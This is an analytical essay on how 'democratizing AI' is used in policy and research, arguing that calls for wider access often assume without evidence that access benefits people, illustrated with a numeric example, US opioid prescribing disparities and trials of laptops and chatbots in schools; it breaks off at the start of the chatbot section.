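# "Democratizing AI" in policy debates, and the assumption that wider access is a net benefit

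## What people mean by "democratizing AI"

"Democratizing AI" can mean widening who uses artificial intelligence, who develops it, who profits from it or who governs it. Companies, governments and researchers all use the phrase, nearly always to recommend something. In April 2026 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, published *Our principles*, a list of five principles to guide the company's work. The first was "Democratization", under which Altman (2026) committed OpenAI to giving everyone access to AI and to working to ensure that democratic processes, not AI labs alone, settle the key decisions about the technology.

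These are quite different promises. A company can go a long way towards the first by selling cheap subscriptions, but the second would require it to give up some of its own say. *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification*, a commentary on the post by the technology news site The Decoder, notes that Altman leaves out another option, a market with many competing providers. If access is what counts, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralization.

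Altman gives his reason for valuing access under a separate principle, where he writes that OpenAI "strongly believe[s]" AI will be "hugely beneficial on the whole". He pairs this belief with a duty to minimize harm, and allows that OpenAI may one day have to trade "some empowerment for more resilience". Other people who use the phrase "democratizing AI" often leave the belief unstated.

### Some terms

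An AI model consists largely of parameters, or weights, which are numbers that are adjusted during training and determine how the model responds to an input. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify, though the developer may keep the training data and code private. A closed model is one that people can use only through its developer's app or interface, so the developer can monitor what they do with it and can switch it off. Open-weight models already made up over half of the commercially available foundation models (general-purpose models on which others build) in spring 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation, transparency and risk in open-weight models*. In August 2026, an analysis of cyber capabilities by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the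 best closed models, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

Public compute is computing power for AI that a government pays for or allocates, usually for researchers and small firms. States have long provided computing for weather forecasting and climate research, and public organizations bought many of the first supercomputers (Ada Lovelace Institute, *Mapping global approaches to public compute*, 2024). A current example is Britain's AI Research Resource, which serves public researchers and small and medium-sized firms. The government has committed £1 billion to expand it at least twentyfold by 2030, according to the OECD's policy database entry *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026).

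The AI divide is unequal access to AI, or unequal gains from it, between groups or countries. People with the same access may gain very different amounts. In *The False Promise of AI Democratization* (2024), the computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates's main complaint about the slogan is that nobody can simply give AI away, because people do not have the same opportunity to use it. When he wrote, only about 68 percent of the world's population had internet access, and OpenAI claimed support for some 50 of the roughly 7,000 languages in use.

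### From company slogan to summit text

At Microsoft's 2016 Ignite conference, its chief executive, Nadella (2016), said that "we have set ourselves a goal of democratizing AI" (*Microsoft Ignite 2016*). An accompanying web page, Microsoft's *Democratizing AI*, described the aim as taking AI "from the ivory towers" and making it accessible for all, and likened this to the printing press. The plan had four parts: software agents, AI features in every application, the same features for outside developers, and an AI supercomputer available to anyone through Microsoft's cloud. All four are products or services, and none concerns who makes decisions. Microsoft does address good and harm near the end of the page, writing that the makers of technology must choose carefully so that it "translates into welfare for all". In another post, from when OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Microsoft described democratizing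 AI as an ambition the two organizations shared.

In 2022 the startup Stability AI went further and let people download its model, Stable Diffusion, which turns a text description into a picture and runs on a consumer graphics card. Emad Mostaque, then its chief executive, spoke of "democratizing image generation" and of enabling billions of people "to be more creative, happy and communicative", as quoted in ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator*. The company's motto was "AI by the people, for the people".

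Governments have since adopted the term. The declaration of the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in New Delhi has a section on "Democratizing AI Resources" (India's Ministry of External Affairs, 2026). The term has been applied in turn to a firm's services, a downloadable model and resources for whole countries, but in each case what is offered is access.

### Four senses of the phrase

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four things that people call democratization, based mainly on how AI companies use the term. The paper was written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI and elsewhere.

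Democratization of use means making a technology easier for a wide range of people to use, as when people spoke of democratizing 3D printers. The standard example for AI is Microsoft's plan to put it into every application. The usual argument is that many people then enjoy the benefits, from entertainment to medical advice for those who live far from a doctor. Seger and colleagues also describe a case where this argument does not hold. An AI tool for discovering drugs can also help someone find new toxins for use as weapons, and the few people who would gain much from direct access to it are mostly pharmaceutical researchers. A restricted group could run the tool, and the resulting medicines could still go to anyone who needs them. So it is possible to spread a technology's benefits without spreading its use, which talk of "access to AI" tends to obscure.

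Democratization of development means helping more people take part in designing and building AI. Stability AI gave this as a reason for opening Stable Diffusion. Mostaque argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam, so everyone needs to be able to build the technology for themselves. Another approach is to build a model collaboratively. In the BigScience project, which the AI company Hugging Face coordinated and the French government funded, more than 1,000 volunteers around the world spent a year building BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages. Proponents add that outside developers will find flaws a company's own staff miss. Seger and colleagues accept that wider participation can bring these benefits, but they caution that open release also lets malicious users modify a model, and that faster progress in AI is not always desirable.

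Democratization of profits means distributing the money AI makes, rather than the technology itself, more widely. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, said it would be a failure if most of the value from AI went to "a handful of companies in the West Coast of the United States". One proposed remedy is a universal basic income, which a state would fund by taxing AI profits. Another is the Windfall Clause, under which firms would commit in advance to donate a meaningful part of their profits in any year when those profits passed a very high threshold, such as 1% of the world's economic output. Neither scheme requires recipients to use AI. Seger's shorter, plain-language account, *What Do We Mean When We Talk About “AI Democratisation”?*, calls this sense democratization of "benefits", although she notes that discussion tends to focus on profits.

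Democratizing governance, unlike the other senses, means spreading influence over decisions about AI, including whether to build a given system, who may use it, and what risks are acceptable. It can use the familiar tools of democratic politics, such as legislation, referenda and public hearings, along with citizens' assemblies, in which a randomly selected, representative group of people hears from experts and deliberates. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has run deliberations of this sort in several countries. Their purpose, according to Seger and colleagues, is legitimacy, which means that people accept the process as fair even when they dislike the result.

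That last sense can conflict with the others. Suppose a country's citizens' assembly votes to confine some powerful class of models to licensed laboratories. The vote makes AI governance more democratic but AI development less so, because independent developers can no longer access the models. Seger and colleagues treat conflicts like this as ordinary politics. Democracies restrict many things, and Seger's examples include speed limits and controls on firearms and medicines.

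The conflict can run the other way too, as the release of Stable Diffusion showed. Mostaque defended the release by saying that he trusted the community, as opposed to having "a centralised, unelected entity" control the technology. The release made AI development more democratic, but Seger finds it ironic that a single unelected company decided for everyone that a tool for making both art and damaging fake pictures of real people should be free to all.

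From these cases, Seger and colleagues conclude that democratizing AI use, development and profits is not good in itself. "Democratization" here means almost the same as "wider access", which can have good or bad consequences. They argue that its value depends on whether it fits the interests and values of the people it affects, and that democratic governance is how to find that out. They recommend saying something like "broad accessibility" when that is all one means, because "democratization" implies that a democratic process would have chosen to make the thing available.

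This is a good argument against moving from "more people can have it" to "it is more democratic". It is a weaker guide to whether access does people good, because two assumptions are at work and Seger and colleagues bring out chiefly the first:

1. The public would choose wider access if someone asked it.
2. The people who get access, and everyone else, will be better off for it.

An electorate can vote for something that harms it or reject something that would have helped it, so what people want can differ from what is good for them. The phrase "interests and values" covers both, which makes the difference easy to miss. A fair vote is strong evidence of what people want, but it is evidence of what is good for them only as far as the voters know what that is.

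Other critics think the word misleads people about power even where access is real. In *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, Rainer Rehak (2025) of the Weizenbaum Institute in Berlin argues that in practice it means broad access for businesses to use AI, and that control of large systems can hardly be democratized at all. He points to the effort a large language model takes, from worldwide data collection to human feedback work that companies largely outsource to poorer countries, all of which they must repeat as the model ages. He compares such models to nuclear power, which only strong central bodies can run. Users lease access from an owner who keeps control. Rehak thinks open release does not change this, because the other ingredients needed to create a model are still missing.

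He probably overstates that last point. Someone who has downloaded a model can alter it and keep using it whatever its developer later decides, which is a kind of control, though only over the existing model. Still, few people are in a position to exercise it. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), which compares openness in AI with openness in fields such as education and publishing, also cautions that public access does not guarantee a shift in power, and that open models mostly benefit developers, particularly those who build applications on top of them.

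### How researchers use the word

Company slogans are meant to sell, so one might expect scientists to use the term with more care. The evidence is not encouraging.

Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, searched papers from the main archive of natural language processing (NLP) research and three leading machine learning (ML) conferences, up to November 2023, for every sentence with a word containing "democra". After they removed irrelevant hits, such as the names of organizations and examples from datasets, 916 excerpts from 506 papers remained. Two of the researchers labelled each excerpt by theme. The most common theme was "democratization", which appeared in 213 papers. The next most common, things that democracy needs or benefits from, appeared in 67.

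Subramonian and colleagues examined what the writers of the 213 papers wanted to democratize, by what means and to what end. In 59% of the papers, the writers didn't say what would bring the democratization about, and in 75% they named no goal. The causes they did name were commonly reductions in computing power, time or cost, and the goals were mostly access and use without expertise. In one excerpt the stated aim is "democratizing the cost of pretraining" (the long first stage of training a model), which is hard to interpret as anything beyond making pretraining cheaper. When researchers in the same fields wrote about democracy in other contexts, they linked it to debate, deliberation and decision-making. The team concludes that "democratization" is a misnomer for access, and suggests that writers either draw on the scholarship about democracy or just write "access".

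There is reason for some caution about the percentages, because only one person coded the causes and goals. Also, about three quarters of the papers with a democracy word had only one, often in the introduction or conclusion, and writers who mention a word in passing seldom state a goal for it. The 75% therefore partly reflects how casually people use the term. To check, the team read 30 of the papers in full and found none whose writers considered what they were democratizing or planned how to do it.

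The second study bears more directly on whether researchers take the benefit for granted. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, required every paper to include a statement of its broader impact and asked researchers to discuss both positive and negative outcomes. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, read a random 300 of the 1,899 statements and sorted the consequences that researchers foresaw. Seventeen statements (5.7%) presented the work as democratizing, meaning that it made some technology available to more people or organizations. Their writers mostly considered this a benefit. One team hoped to help amateurs use machine learning "without any hassle".

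Nanayakkara and colleagues quote one exception at length. Hong and colleagues, who had built a method that makes it easier to create images, wrote that it could help close gaps in who gets to create content. They added that any technology that gives easier access can also lower the barrier for people who would misuse it, for example to make deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of real people). This risk is easy to foresee, so it is odd that so few researchers mentioned it when they were told to list negative outcomes. However, seventeen statements is a small number, and the researchers had some reason to be upbeat because the call for papers allowed the organizers to reject work on ethical grounds, though the conference also told authors that no paper would be rejected because of its impact statement alone.

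The proportions in both samples may well have changed, since the NeurIPS statements predate ChatGPT by two years and the larger collection stops a year after its release. Recent papers give examples but no updated proportions. *AI Benchmark Democratization and Carpentry* (2025), a paper about the standard tests researchers use to compare AI systems, still uses "democratization" to mean lower barriers to entry, and adds open participation. It also describes free software libraries as having "democratized machine learning".

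*AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026), a study of small game studios, is much stricter. The researchers argue that nobody can test the claim that AI "democratizes game development" until someone says along which dimension. They name four: the price of an input, the skill needed to obtain it, the number of games that studios ship, and the number of studios that form. They report that the price of one piece of production planning fell roughly ten-thousandfold. They claim democratization of skill only in part, because generating such a plan now takes no training but judging its quality remains a scarce skill. The number of independent games released on Steam, the online store, nearly doubled between 2022 and 2025, but they don't credit AI with the increase because too much else changed. They did not measure how many studios formed. This is the care that Subramonian and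 colleagues asked for. Even so, all four dimensions concern who gets to make games and how cheaply, so measuring them all would not show whether players, or the people who already made games for a living, are better off.

### Fair shares

The same gap appears in policy arguments. In *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (August 2026), Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, warns that the United States could become a "tokenocracy", named after the tokens, or fragments of text, by which AI companies meter use. He describes a country divided into "those that use AI and those who bear its costs", and wants Congress to step in before the divide worsens. This is a serious claim about distribution, but people who gain access to AI will still bear its costs unless using it also relieves them of those costs.

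His main example is the courts. Landlords hire lawyers and tenants mostly do not, and in deportation cases, having a representative cuts a person's chance of removal by 35 percentage points. Those facts concern human lawyers, so applying them to AI requires assuming that a chatbot would do for a tenant something like what a lawyer does.

Some arguments for wider access to AI assume that AI is beneficial, and others do not. A tenant in a court dispute might reasonably want the same AI tools as the landlord, even if the courts would work better with no AI on either side. That demand for equal access does not depend on AI being good for the courts. The word "democratize" does not distinguish between the two kinds of argument.

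## How an argument for equal access can take the benefit for granted

Frazier's warning about a "tokenocracy" starts from a gap between people who have AI and people who do not. So do most arguments for equal access, and the usual version has four steps:

1. Having AI makes people better off.
2. Some groups have less of it than others.
3. Such gaps are unfair.
4. So governments and companies should widen access.

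Step 1, the benefit premise, is the claim that people who get access will be better off for it. Writers tend to document the gap in access and argue that it is unfair, but leave this premise unstated, presumably because they think it is obvious.

Unequal access is a reason to widen access only if access is a benefit. One can close a gap by giving more to the people who have little or by taking some away from the people who have a lot, and the unfairness alone is no reason to prefer one over the other. If people in one neighbourhood breathe far more traffic fumes than people in another, that gap is unfair too, but nobody proposes to fix it by sending more lorries through the quieter streets.

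The example also shows that step 3 relies on the benefit premise. With traffic fumes, the unfairness is to the people who have more. To say who suffers the unfairness when one group has less AI, one first has to know whether AI is more like clean water or more like fumes. (Someone might object instead to being shut out of a choice, whatever the choice is worth. That is a different argument, and it can do without the benefit premise.)

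Even if the benefit premise is true, it is not enough to establish step 4, because it covers only the people who get access, while a policy affects everyone. A policy's net benefit is all its gains minus all its harms, to users and everyone else, compared with a stated alternative. It is also unclear which people step 1 refers to. Those who already use a technology may have adopted it because it suited them, so their good experience is only a rough guide to how others would fare. Trials in schools and clinics can test this directly.

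### Denying the sentence

A presupposition is something a sentence takes for granted, and it remains assumed even when someone denies the sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives a definition that can also be used as a test. One sentence presupposes another if the second is true whenever either the first or its negation is true. Both "China has stopped stockpiling metals" and "China has not stopped stockpiling metals" presuppose that China used to stockpile metals.

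Possessives work the same way. A handout from the EGG School (2016), a linguistics summer school, gives the examples "John likes his sister" and "John doesn't like his sister", both of which commit the speaker to John having a sister. Similarly, "AI's benefits are shared fairly" and "AI's benefits are not shared fairly" both assume that AI has benefits, so two people who disagree about whether the shares are fair have both accepted that the benefits exist.

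Testing with negation alone can mislead, so the encyclopedia recommends trying several kinds of sentence. A question ("Are AI's benefits shared fairly?") and a guess ("Perhaps AI's benefits are shared fairly") both keep the assumption that AI has benefits, which is good evidence that it is a presupposition. The handout adds a check from the linguist Kai von Fintel. A listener can say "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know that..." about something the speaker took for granted, but the reply sounds odd when it is about the speaker's main point. A listener could say "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know AI had any benefits" here, which also suggests that the benefits are presupposed.

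An argument for equal access to the benefits of AI assumes that AI has some benefits, which hardly anyone would dispute. The policy argument needs the much stronger assumption that the gains outweigh the harms for the people who would get access. Cigarettes have benefits too, but that doesn't show that wider access to them would leave people better off. The problem arises when a speaker moves from the claim that AI has some benefits to the conclusion that people would be better off overall, without anyone having examined that conclusion.

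Some phrases imply more than the word "benefits" does. "Rural schools are missing out on AI" and "Rural schools are not missing out on AI" both imply that AI is worth having. "Left behind" and "deprived of" work the same way. "Rural schools use AI less than city schools do" only compares usage, so someone who thinks AI is bad for children can accept it.

Presupposing something is not wrong in itself. In the encyclopedia's account of his view, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker treats a presupposition as something a speaker would normally expect the people in the conversation to accept already. A doctor who talks to other doctors about "the benefits of vaccination" does not have to present the evidence each time. But listeners often accept a presupposition that is new to them and carry on, which linguists call accommodation. A belief in AI's net benefit could spread this way among people who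 have never heard an argument for it.

### Putting something else in AI's place

Another way to expose the benefit premise is to apply the same argument to a different technology. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, gives two good examples. In the 1950s, American parents could buy their children the Gilbert U-238 Atomic Energy Lab, a toy kit that contained real uranium and the means to measure its radioactivity. More recently, 3-D printers have let anyone with the right materials print a plastic gun that might get past a metal detector. Access widened in both cases, and "democratized" describes them as well as it describes AI.

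The same argument can be made about the kit. Some children have uranium and others do not, depending on what their parents can afford, and that is unfair, so the government should subsidize uranium for poor children. The reasoning about the gap is as good as it was before. If uranium is replaced with clean water or school meals, the argument sounds fine again, although its logic has not changed. In each case it needs the unstated premise that access benefits the children. Listeners supply that premise for water without noticing, but they are not willing to supply it for uranium.

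The test is limited and easy to misuse. Uranium and printed guns are extreme cases, and an argument's failure for them is no evidence that it fails for AI. It shows only that the argument needs a premise about AI in particular. Acosta-Navas and colleagues avoid this mistake. Writing after Meta had described the release of a large language model to researchers as "democratizing AI", they list ways such models could do harm, from disinformation to drug recipes, but also say that wider access to AI is not necessarily bad.

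They also consider the reply that "democratizing AI" might mean spreading its benefits, and that spreading benefits can't be bad. They answer that talk of benefits or the "social good" leaves open what counts as good, who decides, and how the good things reach people, and that these questions have to be settled collectively. This is reasonable, but a good procedure for choosing among benefits, like any vote, doesn't guarantee that what is chosen will help. A simpler answer is that there is no objection to spreading the benefits without the harms, but giving people access rarely does this, because whoever gets the tool gets its harms too.

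A fairer substitute than uranium would be something that greatly helps some people and greatly harms others, when it is hard to tell in advance who will be helped and who will be harmed. Prescription painkillers fit that description, and in the United States one group had much less access to them than another.

### Two groups of a hundred people

An invented example shows how much the argument depends on the missing premise. Groups A and B have 100 people each. In A, 80 people use an AI tool, and in B only 20 do. A government programme raises B's number to 80, adding 60 users. This example leaves out the programme's cost and assumes that everyone who gets access uses the tool.

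If each user gains 5 units of well-being, B gains 60 × 5 = 300 and A is unaffected. If each user loses 5, B loses 300. In the second case, the gap in access had kept B from that loss, even though any chart of the AI divide would have shown B as the group that needed help.

In the third case, use also harms people who did not choose to use anything. Each user again gains 5 but causes 6 units of harm, spread evenly over all 200 people. Fraud or a flood of junk content might work roughly like this. The 60 new users gain 300 and cause 360 of harm, of which each group bears 180. So B gains 300 − 180 = 120, A loses 180, and the total falls by 60.

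| Effect of each new user | Change for A | Change for B | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User gains 5 | 0 | +300 | +300 |
| User loses 5 | 0 | −300 | −300 |
| User gains 5, everyone shares a harm of 6 | −180 | +120 | −60 |

In every row, the gap is the same size and the same programme closes it. Only the effects per user differ, and the data on who uses what contain no information about those effects.

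In the third case, the programme removes the inequality but leaves both groups worse off than if nobody had the tool. Before the programme, 100 users caused 600 units of harm, 300 to each group. A's users gained 400, so A had a net gain of 100, while B's users gained 100, so B had a net loss of 200. After the programme, 160 users cause 960 units of harm, 480 to each group. Each group's users gain 400, so each group has a net loss of 80.

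Still, B was right to want the programme, because as long as A goes on using the tool, B is better off at −80 than at −200. Each person in B is also right to want it, since a new user gains 5 and bears only 6/200, or 0.03, of the harm their own use causes. If the government had instead cut A down to 20 users, both groups would stand at −20, which is better than −80, but A would presumably resist the cut.

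More generally, if each user gains *b* and causes a harm of *c* spread evenly over everyone, the programme changes B's position by 60(*b* − *c*/2) and the total by 60(*b* − *c*). If *b* is 5, B gains whenever *c* is below 10, but the total rises only when *c* is below 5. When *c* is between 5 and 10, a careful study of B would find that access helped the people who got it, even though the policy did net harm. Someone who gives extra weight to gains for the poorer group might still support the policy, but they would need to state that weighting.

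These conclusions depend on the harm falling evenly. If all of it fell on B, as it might if fraudsters mostly targeted their neighbours, B would lose 60 and A nothing. The figures are also based on the same gain for every user, but the people who would gain most from a tool often adopt it early. In that case the next 60 users would gain less than the existing ones did, so an estimate based on existing users would be too high.

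### Opioid prescribing in the United States

From the 1990s, American doctors prescribed opioid painkillers such as oxycodone far more freely than before, partly because drug companies marketed them aggressively. Doctors prescribed them much less to Black patients than to White ones. *Racial Bias in the US Opioid Epidemic* (Santoro and Santoro, 2018), a review of earlier research, put the rate for non-White patients at half that for White ones. *Association of Patient Race and Ethnicity With Differences in Opioid Prescribing* (Ly, 2021) used records of 274,771 older people with new back pain and found that the same primary care doctors were more likely to prescribe opioids to their White patients than to their Black, Hispanic or Asian and Pacific Islander ones.

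In 2000, there was a strong case for treating this as an access problem. Pain relief is good, and Black patients got less of it, partly because of false beliefs about their bodies. The conclusion would have been that doctors should prescribe to them as they did to White patients.

Alexander, Kiang and Barbieri (2018), in *Trends in Black and White Opioid Mortality in the United States, 1979–2015*, used all US death certificates from those years to calculate age-adjusted rates of death involving opioids. In 1979 the rate was higher for Black Americans (0.62 per 100,000) than for White Americans (0.44). From the mid-1990s to 2010 the White rate climbed steeply, mainly because of prescription painkillers, while the Black rate hardly changed. By 2010 the White rate was more than twice the Black rate.

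*How Racial Bias May Have Saved 14,000 Black Lives* (Frakt and Monkovic, 2019) reports a later calculation that Kiang made for the article. If Black Americans had died from prescription opioids at the White rate, there would have been 14,124 more Black deaths between 1999 and 2017. Kiang called this a good example of how "more medical care is not necessarily a good thing".

This appears to fit the second row of the table, where a gap in access protected the group with less access. But there are several reasons to be careful with it.

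The 14,124 figure measures the gap in deaths, but does not show that the gap in prescribing caused all of it. Alexander and colleagues did not measure prescribing but cited other work for it. Drug companies also aimed their marketing at White rural areas, where prescribing was already high, so doctors' bias was not the only difference. Kiang's calculation assumes that the public response would have been the same if more Black Americans had been dying, and it leaves out any resulting change in heroin and fentanyl deaths. Medical Xpress (2021) also reported New York University research in which Black Americans were as likely as White Americans to use prescription opioids in the mid-2000s and 2010s. Equal use and a gap in prescribing could both be true if Black patients got smaller or fewer doses, but "fewer prescriptions, fewer deaths" is too simple an explanation.

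Untreated pain was a harm too, and the death figures do not include it. Utsha Khatri, Shoshana Aronowitz and Eugenia South, three clinicians at the University of Pennsylvania, make this case in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The opioid crisis shows why racism in health care is always harmful* (2019), where they reject the word "protective" altogether. They argue that untreated pain damages people's earnings, friendships and mental health. They had also treated many patients who turned to street drugs because they could not get relief from a doctor, and street pills that look like oxycodone may contain a lethal dose of fentanyl.

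Their argument treats two claims as one, that doctors wronged these patients and that the patients ended up worse off. The first is surely right however things turned out, but the second depends on outcomes, and the evidence about pain and street drugs matters a good deal to it. It is possible to wrong someone and, by luck, spare them something worse. Nobody in this dispute has weighed years of untreated pain against several thousand deaths, so whether lower prescribing left Black Americans better or worse off overall is unknown.

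Two studies looked for the protective effect in individual people. Swift, Glymour and colleagues expected to find it in *Racial discrimination in medical care settings and opioid pain reliever misuse* (2019). They studied 3,528 Black and White adults followed since the 1980s, comparing reports of racial discrimination in medical care up to 2000 with later misuse of opioid painkillers. About 20% of Black participants reported discrimination, against 1% of White ones, and fewer Black participants reported misuse (5.8% against 8.0%). If discrimination explained the lower misuse, the difference between the races should have shrunk once the analysis set discrimination to zero for everyone. Instead it grew, with the odds of misuse for Black participants going from 0.71 times the White odds to 0.63 times. Participants who reported no discrimination also had roughly half the odds of misuse of those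 who did.

This fits poorly with the protective story, although the study does not test it directly. It recorded whether people felt they had been treated worse in medical care because of their race, not which drugs they received. A patient may never notice that a doctor has written a weaker prescription. The margins of error around 0.71 and 0.63 also overlap heavily.

*Racial Disparities in Unmet Pain Treatment Preference, Pain Treatment Satisfaction* (Nguemeni Tiako, Engel-Rebitzer et al., 2025) examined prescribing more directly. It reanalysed a trial in which emergency patients with back or kidney-stone pain said beforehand whether they wanted opioids. Among the 735 people with complete data, 22% of Black patients wanted opioids and went home without them, compared with 15% of White patients. Three months later, Black patients in that position scored higher on a questionnaire about risky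 opioid use, and an unmet wish for opioids raised their scores more than it raised White patients' scores. The follow-up was short, the analysis was missing over 40% of the original participants, and the researchers had not assigned anyone to go without opioids. The trial also recruited between 2017 and 2019, when street opioids were far deadlier than in 2000. The finding suggests that withholding opioids can push people towards riskier opioid use, and that how often this happens depends on what other drugs are for sale.

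Later deaths support that. From about 2010, heroin and then fentanyl became the main causes of opioid deaths, and these drugs reach people without a doctor's involvement. Alexander and colleagues note that the Black opioid death rate more than doubled in five years, without an earlier wave of prescription deaths to explain it. *Evaluation of Increases in Drug Overdose Mortality Rates in the US* (Friedman and Hansen, 2022) covers overdose deaths from all drugs. Between 2010 and 2020, the rate per 100,000 rose from 7.9 to 36.8 for Black Americans and from 15.8 to 31.6 for White Americans. *Drug Overdose Deaths in the United States, 2023–2024* (Garnett and Miniño, 2026) gives rates of 48.9 for Black Americans and 33.1 for White Americans in 2023. Both fell sharply in 2024, to 33.8 and 24.7, but the Black rate was still more than a third higher.

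The later deaths do not cancel any protection the prescribing gap gave earlier, but they do show that it was limited to one supply of drugs and ended when that supply changed. It is still disputed what would have happened if Black patients had been prescribed more painkillers. More of them might have been addicted when fentanyl arrived, since people often moved from painkillers to heroin, or better pain treatment might have kept some of them away from street drugs. Kiang's estimate accounts for neither possibility.

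Giving all patients the level of access White patients had would have been a mistake in any event. CreakyJoints, a website for people with arthritis, quotes a study led by the physician Nancy Morden, which found that Black and White patients of the same hospital systems received opioids in very different patterns. Morden's team thought the difference probably reflected both "overtreatment of white patients and undertreatment of Black patients". If so, neither group's level of access was the right target for the other, and measuring the gap between them could not have shown what the right level was.

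The argument for equal access holds easily for buprenorphine, a drug that controls cravings in people addicted to opioids. The article by Khatri, Aronowitz and South cites research in which Black patients were 77% less likely than White patients to get a prescription for it, after allowing for insurance and other factors. The patients, the health system and the kind of gap are much the same as with oxycodone, but there is good evidence that people who need buprenorphine do better with it, so the gap is a reason to act.

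### Pro-innovation bias

Researchers who study how new technologies spread named this habit long before anyone talked of an AI divide. The American sociologist Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book *Diffusion of Innovations* made the subject popular, criticized his own field in later editions for what he called its pro-innovation bias, the assumption that everyone in a society should adopt an innovation, preferably soon, and that nobody should reject it.

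One example came from his own fieldwork in the 1950s, when he interviewed an Iowa farmer who refused the new weed sprays and chemical fertilizers because he thought they were killing the songbirds and earthworms. By the standards of agricultural experts at the time, that made the farmer a "laggard". A few decades later, some people would have paid extra for his corn because it was organic.

Rogers attributed the bias to two causes. The organizations that paid for diffusion research were often promoting the innovation being studied, and an innovation that spread was easier to study than one people had sensibly rejected, because researchers could interview its adopters. Both causes may also affect research on AI, where the companies that sell it publish a good deal of the data on who uses it.

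Hormone therapy is another medical example, besides opioids. Swift and colleagues cite research by Krieger and others, who noted that doctors prescribed it less often to Black women. They suggested that this was a likely reason Black women had lower rates of breast cancer in the 1990s, before a large study, the Women's Health Initiative, linked the treatment to the disease. Before those findings, a researcher who looked only at uptake would have seen the lower prescribing as another case of the health system underserving Black women.

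### What the speaker may have meant

The best reply on behalf of people who argue for equal access is that they have not overlooked anything. No speech can prove everything it relies on, and a minister who talks about fair shares may have already made the case for AI's benefits, or may be relying on someone else's case. The minister may also mean only that if there are gains, they should be shared. On either reading the argument is sound enough, and a critic who objects to the phrase "AI's benefits" is being pedantic.

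Both readings are often right, so it matters how to recognize them.

If a speaker has argued for the benefit elsewhere, readers should be able to find that argument. Altman's *Our principles* is a partial example. It states his belief in AI's benefits outright, so readers can challenge that premise, but a statement of belief is not evidence that the premise is true. When there is evidence, it should be about the same people and product as the argument. A study of programmers who chose to use an AI assistant does not support a claim about pupils whose school has bought one, and a finding about AI in general does not support a claim about the product a government is about to subsidize.

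An argument's wording can show whether it treats AI's benefit as conditional. In "If there is a knave, then the knave stole the tarts", an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the speaker is not committed to there being a knave, because the opening clause leaves his existence open. Likewise, someone who says "If AI produces gains, its gains should go to everyone" is not committed to AI producing gains. But the word "if" is not enough. When Kevin Scott of Microsoft said it would be a failure if a few West Coast companies got most of AI's value, his "if" was about who gets the value, and he still took for granted that there would be value.

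It is harder to judge whether a statement about future technology takes the benefit for granted. Seger and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Altman that OpenAI wanted the benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), access to it and its governance to be "widely and fairly shared". Altman was describing hopes for a technology that did not yet exist, so it is natural to take him to mean whatever benefits there turn out to be. The same words about a chatbot already on sale should be read less charitably, because people can check whether it is beneficial.

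Where the wording does not settle whether an argument assumes the benefit, the recommendation usually will, because it shows what the speaker would have people do if the gains failed to appear. Under the Windfall Clause, nobody owes anything unless the enormous profits materialize. A plan to buy every school an AI subscription this year, by contrast, goes ahead whether or not the subscriptions help pupils, so the case for it depends on the premise that they will, however often the speaker says "if". Plans to run a trial first, set a review date or stop paying if results are poor fall somewhere in between, and they are a fair sign that the speaker regards the benefit as an open question.

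Sometimes it is unclear from a text whether the benefit is assumed or is a condition of the recommendation. A charitable reader can then add the condition and see what the recommendation amounts to. "AI's benefits must reach rural schools" becomes "if AI helps pupils in rural schools, those schools should have it". Hardly anyone would disagree with that, but it gives a minister no reason to buy AI for those schools until someone has found out whether it helps the pupils.

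## Does access help the people it is meant for? Evidence from schools and clinics

Campaigners for wider access to AI cite schools and clinics more than anything else, often mentioning children who have no teacher or patients who have no doctor. Researchers have now run several trials to test whether AI helps pupils in rural schools. In a good trial, researchers give a tool to some people at random, so that on average they differ from the rest only in having it. The results so far range from harm to no effect to gains larger than most education programmes achieve.

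### One Laptop per Child

The One Laptop per Child programme supplied cheap personal laptops to pupils in 40 countries. Peru's government introduced it in randomly chosen rural primary schools in 2009, and by the end of that year almost every pupil in those schools had a laptop. Because the laptops reached the children, Peru is a good test of what access achieves by itself.

Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru*, tracked 531 schools, some with the programme and some without, until 2019. An earlier evaluation had found no effect on school performance after 15 months, which may have been too soon for teachers to have learned to use the machines. With the longer follow-up, Cueto and colleagues could rule out any gain above 0.05 standard deviations on national second-grade exams from 2009 to 2016. A gain of that size would move a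 pupil from the middle of the range to about the 52nd percentile. Pupils in the laptop schools were no more likely to finish school or enter university, and the share who moved up a grade each year was 1 percentage point lower.

Those pupils became better at using that laptop, but the skill hardly carried over to desktop computers and not at all to the internet. The plan called for 40 hours of teacher training, yet teachers' own digital skills did not improve, and computer use in class rose only a little. From 2011 the government also sent some laptops to the comparison schools, which makes the comparison less clear in later years, but the findings also hold for the early years, when the difference in access was largest.

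### Chatbots in schools

A chatbot can explain things and answer questions, which a laptop alone cannot, so the evidence from Peru does not settle the question for AI. The clearest evidence of harm comes from an experiment with nearly 1,000 pupils at a large high school in Turkey. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues described it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which they published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

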